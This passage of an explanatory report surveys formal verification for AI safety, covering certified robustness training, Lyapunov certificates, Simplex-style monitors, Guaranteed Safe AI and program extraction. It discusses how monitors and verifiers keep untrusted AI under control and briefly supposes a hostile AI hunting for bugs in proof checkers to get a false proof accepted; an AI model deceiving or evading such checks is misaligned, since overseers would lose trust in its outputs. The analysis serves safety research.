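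Surprisingly, tighter bounds consistently work worse in training than looser ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, and that only interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are accurate.

The best current methods mix the two losses:

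α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss from an attack)

The mixture no longer overestimates the worst case, so a low value does not prove that the property holds, even for the training images. A verifier has to check each image afterwards. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack part of the mixture with a comparison to a second network, the teacher, which has had only adversarial training.

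The 2026 competition includes networks trained by Konstantin Kaulen, one of its organisers. The table compares two of them with the results that Melis and colleagues list. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it is also proven to label correctly when every colour value may change by up to 2/255 or 8/255.

| Network for CIFAR-10 | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
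|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition networks | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Interval bounds only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Adversarial training only (AD-CERT's teachers) | 88.7% | about 0% | 73.6% | about 0% |

At 2/255, the competition network beats the best published result on both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, it has higher standard accuracy than the best ReLU network and about the same certified accuracy, but SortNet's certified accuracy is five points higher. SortNet's architecture has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so at the larger perturbation size, building a guarantee into the layers gives higher certified accuracy than only encouraging it through training.

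The last row shows how much accuracy is lost to make proofs possible. At 2/255, the adversarially trained teacher's standard accuracy is nine points higher than AD-CERT's, and it also resists attacks on more images, 72.4% against 68.4%. But the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The true share of images on which the teacher is robust therefore lies between about 0% and 72.4%, while for AD-CERT it lies between 65.1% and 68.4%. A user who needs to know how robust a network is may prefer AD-CERT, even though the teacher may well be more robust. At 8/255, where the changes to an image are still hard to see, the gap in standard accuracy grows to 20 points.

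These figures may be slightly too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. When they instead chose settings using a fifth of the training images, set aside for this purpose, every method did worse at 2/255. Having fewer images left for training may explain part of the drop.

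They also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Training on interval bounds alone certified 35.0% of the images in 2021, and more elaborate methods have added less than one percentage point for ReLU networks in the five years since.

Needing a proof afterwards is also a problem when the network is in use. The 66.0% figure covers only a fixed set of test images, so a user can't infer from it whether the network is robust on the next image. The user has to run the verifier on that image, which may take minutes, and that is too slow for a car. A Lipschitz network computes its certificate along with its answer.

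### Controllers that come with a certificate

A useful guarantee for a controller covers every state in a region, unlike a guarantee about a single image. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step until the system reaches the target, a system that starts in a region of the form V < c can never leave it, because leaving would require V to rise.

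Take a cart with position p and speed v. In each step, p increases by v, and a controller adds −p − 2v to the speed. The next state is therefore

p′ = p + v and v′ = −(p + v)

The search for V can proceed as a dialogue between a learner and a verifier, much like counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. The learner proposes V = p² + v². The verifier returns the counterexample p = 1, v = 1. The next state is p = 2, v = −2, so V rises from 2 to 8.
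2. The learner changes V to p² + v² + 2(p + v)². At the next state p′ + v′ = 0, so V becomes 2(p + v)². It has fallen by exactly p² + v², which is positive everywhere except at the target. The verifier accepts.

In practice, both the controller and V are neural networks, and the learner trains them on every counterexample found so far. Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced this loop for neural Lyapunov functions in 2019. If a third network describes how the system moves, the three can be combined into one, and an ordinary network verifier can check that V falls. The loop may never end, because a suitable pair of networks may not exist or training may not find it. If it ends, the guarantee covers the whole region, but only for the model of the system.

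The systems are still small. One of the competition's benchmarks is to verify a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a six-dimensional state. Another covers nine standard control tasks with two to six dimensions. It uses safety certificates, which define a set of states and require that every state in it is safe and that no step leaves it. They don't require the system to reach a target. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but the proof has to hold for the whole bounded state space, which is much harder than proving robustness near one image.

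If a suitable V is already known, a projection can force it to decrease. For example, suppose the network chooses u, the rate at which x changes, and V = x². Requiring V to fall at a rate of at least V means that 2xu ≤ −x². At x = 2, this is u ≤ −1, so if the network proposes 0.5, the projection changes it to −1, the nearest allowed value. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes the same projection for a learned model of how a system moves. This makes the model stable by construction, but not necessarily the real system.

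### Monitoring an unproven controller

Another option is to leave the network unproven and verify something simpler that can overrule it. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, long before anyone used it for neural networks. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but has no proof
- a simple fallback controller, with a proof that it keeps the system safe from any state in a set R
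- a monitor, which lets the advanced controller act only if the system will certainly still be in R at the next check

R works like a loop invariant. The system starts in R, the monitor prevents the advanced controller from taking it out of R, and the fallback controller can take over at any time. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network can be any size, and its developers can retrain it every day.

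For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops a car with speed v within v²/10 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and between checks the network might accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². By the next check, the car could have travelled 2.0 metres and reached 20.2 m/s, and it would then need 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore start braking if the obstacle is less than 42.8 metres away.

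The monitor has to measure every quantity in this calculation to within a known error. If the distance may be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the threshold rises to 45.9 metres. The threshold also depends on how well the car can brake. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the car would need 206 metres, so the monitor must either measure the grip or always assume the worst and make the car drive slowly.

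If any of these measurements depends on an unproven network, the proof is only as reliable as that network. This is the main weakness of the approach for cars that rely on cameras. Radar can measure the distance to an obstacle without identifying it, so a monitor can enforce "don't hit anything solid", but not "give way to people waiting to cross", which requires recognising that they are people and that they want to cross.

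A safe fallback must also exist. A car can usually stop, although doing so on a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. If the monitor is too cautious, the fallback will be in control so often that the network is of little use.

### Which properties can be built in

Designers can build a property into a neural network if they can state it as a formula over numbers the system already has, and if either every layer preserves the property or a final step can enforce it. Ranges, monotonicity, conservation laws and limits on sensitivity qualify. Stability qualifies when designers know a Lyapunov function and have an accurate model of the system.

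A neural network cannot be built to guarantee that it recognises objects correctly, because nobody can state that property as the kind of formula such a guarantee needs. Building in other properties does not ensure correct recognition. For example, a network that gives every image the same scores is monotone, has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and keeps its outputs in any chosen range, but it cannot tell one object from another.

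## Should advanced AI systems deliver verified programs instead of acting directly?

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe in the ways that matter most, or build such a guarantee into its layers. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, therefore envisage a world where the most powerful systems in use are generally not neural networks. Developers would use networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, have AI turn these into ordinary programs with machine-checked proofs, and deploy only the programs. Computer chips would refuse to run powerful software that lacked a proof. The argument needs five premises:

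1. Large networks are too opaque for anyone to prove much about them.
2. People can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.
3. AI is becoming able to write programs and find proofs about them.
4. People can specify the properties that matter for safety.
5. An ordinary program can do what the network does.

Even critics accept that large networks are too opaque to verify. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. The certificates for GPT-2, a much smaller model, are very limited, which supports his point. But a network's opacity doesn't prevent proofs about a particular plan or program it produces.

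### Proving that an action is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that can keep the network. The paper has 17 authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro. A Guaranteed Safe AI system, as they define it, relies on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
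- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

For example, suppose an AI system controls the outflow of a reservoir that contains 80 units of water and overflows above 100. In the world model, at most 5 units flow in per hour. The system proposes to release 2 units per hour for the next six hours. In the worst case, the level rises by 3 units per hour and reaches 98, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a seven-hour version of the plan, because the level could reach 101. The verifier doesn't examine the network that produced the plan, so the network can be any size.

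However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a storm brings 6 units per hour, the level reaches 104 and the reservoir overflows, even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to take such uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten decisions per second, this lower bound is about 96.5% for one hour and practically zero for a year. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time and watching for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over, as in the Simplex architecture.

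They rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | A complete account of what people might want in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

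A single system can mix levels. It might use a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

### A proof that nobody has read

A proof from an untrusted AI system is useful only if people can check it without having to understand it. Mathematicians had to check a proof this way in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional proof. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself.

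The work took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after the announcement. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that two independent checkers accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3.

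Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on this difference between finding a proof and checking one. They mention a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, another proof language. A person can read the whole checker, however long the proof is. They would let AI write the program and the proof, but never the checker.

The checkers established only that the proof matches the formal statement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean cannot confirm that this statement is the famous problem. People had to do that, and in this case it was fairly easy, because the statement is short:

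if ζ(s) = 0, then s is a negative even integer or the real part of s is 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of the statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a more convenient wording. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll formalised a proof of a well-known theorem about prime numbers, which is some evidence that their definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the library's version, and HeadTopics reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

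This is strong evidence that people can trust a proof without understanding it, even if its author makes mistakes. It is weaker evidence that they can trust a proof whose author wants to deceive them, since nobody suggests that Claude was trying to get a false proof accepted. A hostile AI system would look for bugs in the checkers, though it would have to get the same false proof past several of them. Safety specifications will usually be much longer than one line, as Signal's were.

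The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that he was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, but someone who uses a cryptographic library doesn't need to know why its proof works. Anyone who has to change the library may need to.

### How well the forecast about proofs has held up

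In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to transform theorem proving soon. The best evidence at the time was that the share of Metamath theorems that AI could prove had risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. They also expected language models to divide a proof into smaller goals, which greatly reduces the search. For example, if each symbol can take two values, a 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, but searching for two 20-symbol halves separately involves only about two million.

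Their forecast has held up well. Within three years, models had verified an entire cryptographic library and found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models still fail on most competition problems that require both a Rust program and a proof. Metz reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to do mathematics, and that software is much messier.

### What would a specification of harm contain?

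Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they can cover only approximations of the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. This did not guarantee a safe landing, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

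Supporters of verification have long known about this problem. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, listed modelling the environment and writing formal specifications among five main challenges, and Seshia later co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. *Trustworthy AI* (2020), by Jeannette Wing, another of that paper's authors, explains that engineers often prove a property P of a system M only under explicit assumptions E about its environment:

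E, M ⊨ P

The symbol ⊨ means that P holds for M whenever E is true. For the car in a crosswind, E included limits on how fast the wind could change and how far off the sensor could be.

The disagreement is about which environments people can describe well enough. Machines that make DNA to order are a common test case. Compare two specifications for them:

- The machine rejects every order that matches a list of known pathogens.
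- The machine rejects every order that could harm people.

Checking DNA sequences against a list of harmful ones involves only strings of letters, so ordinary software verification could handle it, although a harmful sequence that isn't on the list would pass. Verifying that a sequence is harmless would require a model of what any piece of DNA could do in a human body. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to show its effects. Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

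Dickson's objection applies to two broad proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that can verify for *any* given sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to refuse anything that isn't provably safe for humans. A reply to Dickson objects that the proposal was only to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can produce certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do offer that as a near-term example, but it isn't all they propose.

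Dalrymple and colleagues have a better answer for environments that nobody can predict. The world model can allow a person to do anything within a certain range, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe whatever the person does. This could work for a car, because a pedestrian can move only a short distance in a second. It is much less promising for a chatbot, because if the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, almost every useful answer could harm somebody, and the verifier would have to reject it.

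They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when people can test the assumptions, as when an engineer compares "at most 5 units per hour" with records of past floods. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that it matches reality. He would rather spend that time analysing specific threats directly.

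AI could help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Dickson doubts that AI will help much with models of the physical world before it's too late.

### Which networks could a program replace?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing a network with a program need not reduce performance, because networks are special only in how they learn. Training can follow a gradient towards better weights, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no gradient. Once training has produced a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently.

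Extracting a verified program from a neural network assumes that the network has learned an algorithm that can be written down compactly. Every trained network is already a program, and copying its weights into Python would not make it easier to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists extracting verified code from AI systems as a research direction, illustrates the difference with two human skills. A physicist who discovers an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually program it, but can't program the image processing they use to recognise their mother.

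In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that cats can't code any of what they know and people can code a modest fraction. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a very advanced AI system could turn much more of its knowledge into programs. He offers no measurements to support this. In 2023, he and Omohundro worried that an AI system might not be able to do this until it had human-level general intelligence, which some researchers would consider too late.

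Their alternative is to have a second AI system extract the algorithm from the first one's weights. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built an automatic method of this kind, named MIPS, for small recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For a network that adds two binary numbers, MIPS works roughly as follows:

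1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that makes no mistakes on the test examples.
2. It simplifies the weights, for example by rounding any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It collects the hidden states, which form four tight clusters. Two bits are enough to label four clusters, and here they represent the latest digit of the answer and the carry.
4. It lists how these bits change for each possible input, and looks for the shortest formulas that fit the list.

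With c and d for the next two digits and b for the carry, the extracted program computes:

- digit = 1 if b + c + d is odd, otherwise 0
- new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the method that children learn at school, but in binary. To add 3 (11) and 1 (01), it starts from the right. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1, then 1, 0 and the carry give 0 and carry 1. The last carry becomes the leftmost digit, so the answer is 100, which is 4.

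Hidden states can also represent whole numbers, in which case MIPS looks for regular spacing. For instance, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the program can use 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead.

Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the extracted program adds all binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test. They didn't need to prove that it always agrees with the network, because it only has to meet the specification of addition. But this proof requires someone to know that the task is addition. If a method like MIPS extracted a program from a pedestrian detector, there would be no full specification to verify it against.

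MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, after the researchers left out any that their networks could not learn perfectly. It failed to extract a program for finding the most frequent digit in a sequence, because the network stored the relevant information as continuous quantities instead of bits or whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not. Michaud and colleagues did the verification in Dafny by hand and call their work a modest first attempt.

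More recent work, such as *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), studies attention in transformers. Explaining attention is still far from writing a program that could replace a whole language model. Having a language model write both the program and the proof has produced much larger verified programs so far, and Tegmark's talk focuses on this approach.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts it can replace general AI. He doesn't expect ordinary programs to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers who gave up networks would fall behind. He also thinks an AI system used only as a tool would not stay that way for long. A user can ask the system for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and run both steps in a loop.

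Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would prevent this if it blocked any such loop that lacked a proof, but every maker of powerful chips would have to adopt it. In an earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested making human-level general AI illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds. The proposal therefore depends on politics and chip manufacturing as well as mathematics.

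### Modest and strong versions

| Version | What people would prove | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Selected software, such as kernels, cryptography and login systems, resists attack | Nearly everyone in this debate, including Hatfield-Dodds |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | An AI system keeps the risk of harm below a stated limit, according to a world model | Dalrymple and colleagues, as part of a portfolio with testing and other methods |
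| Strong | Every powerful AI system in use is a program with a proof that it meets human requirements | Tegmark and Omohundro |

The modest version has become more urgent, because leading AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, as Metz reports. It is also easier to specify. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest the requirement that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A verified lock with that code would still meet its specification. Similarly, a verified kernel can stop an AI agent from opening a file without permission, but not from misusing a file it is allowed to open. Dalrymple and colleagues write that attackers have also broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

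Tegmark and Omohundro argue for the strong version, that no other approach can guarantee control of advanced AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the assumptions. They reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it.

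But this doesn't show that anyone can find a proof when the property holds. The shortest proof might be far too long, as it may be for some ReLU networks. The theorem also applies only to the mathematical description of the system, so the real reservoir could still overflow in a storm.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physical theories change. Dalrymple and colleagues address this reasonably by requiring the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. *On Controllability of AI* also contains the broader claim that it is probably impossible to prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems. The millions of lines of proof about Signal are evidence against this, at least for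 systems that people designed in separate parts.

Investors are mainly funding the modest version. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that Axiom, a year-old company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Its rival Harmonic is worth almost as much. Both started with mathematics and now want to verify code. Clark Barrett of &Truth also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper.

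Tegmark said in his talk that his group was helping to produce the first formally verified messaging app, Signal. DeepMind's proof covers only the app's protocol.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the Guaranteed Safe AI paper appeared, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop that approach. The most informative result from such a programme would be a guarantee about a physical system, such as a power grid, that outsiders could compare with how the system then behaves. The proofs about Signal and the Riemann hypothesis can't provide that comparison, because neither depends on a model of the physical world outside the computer.
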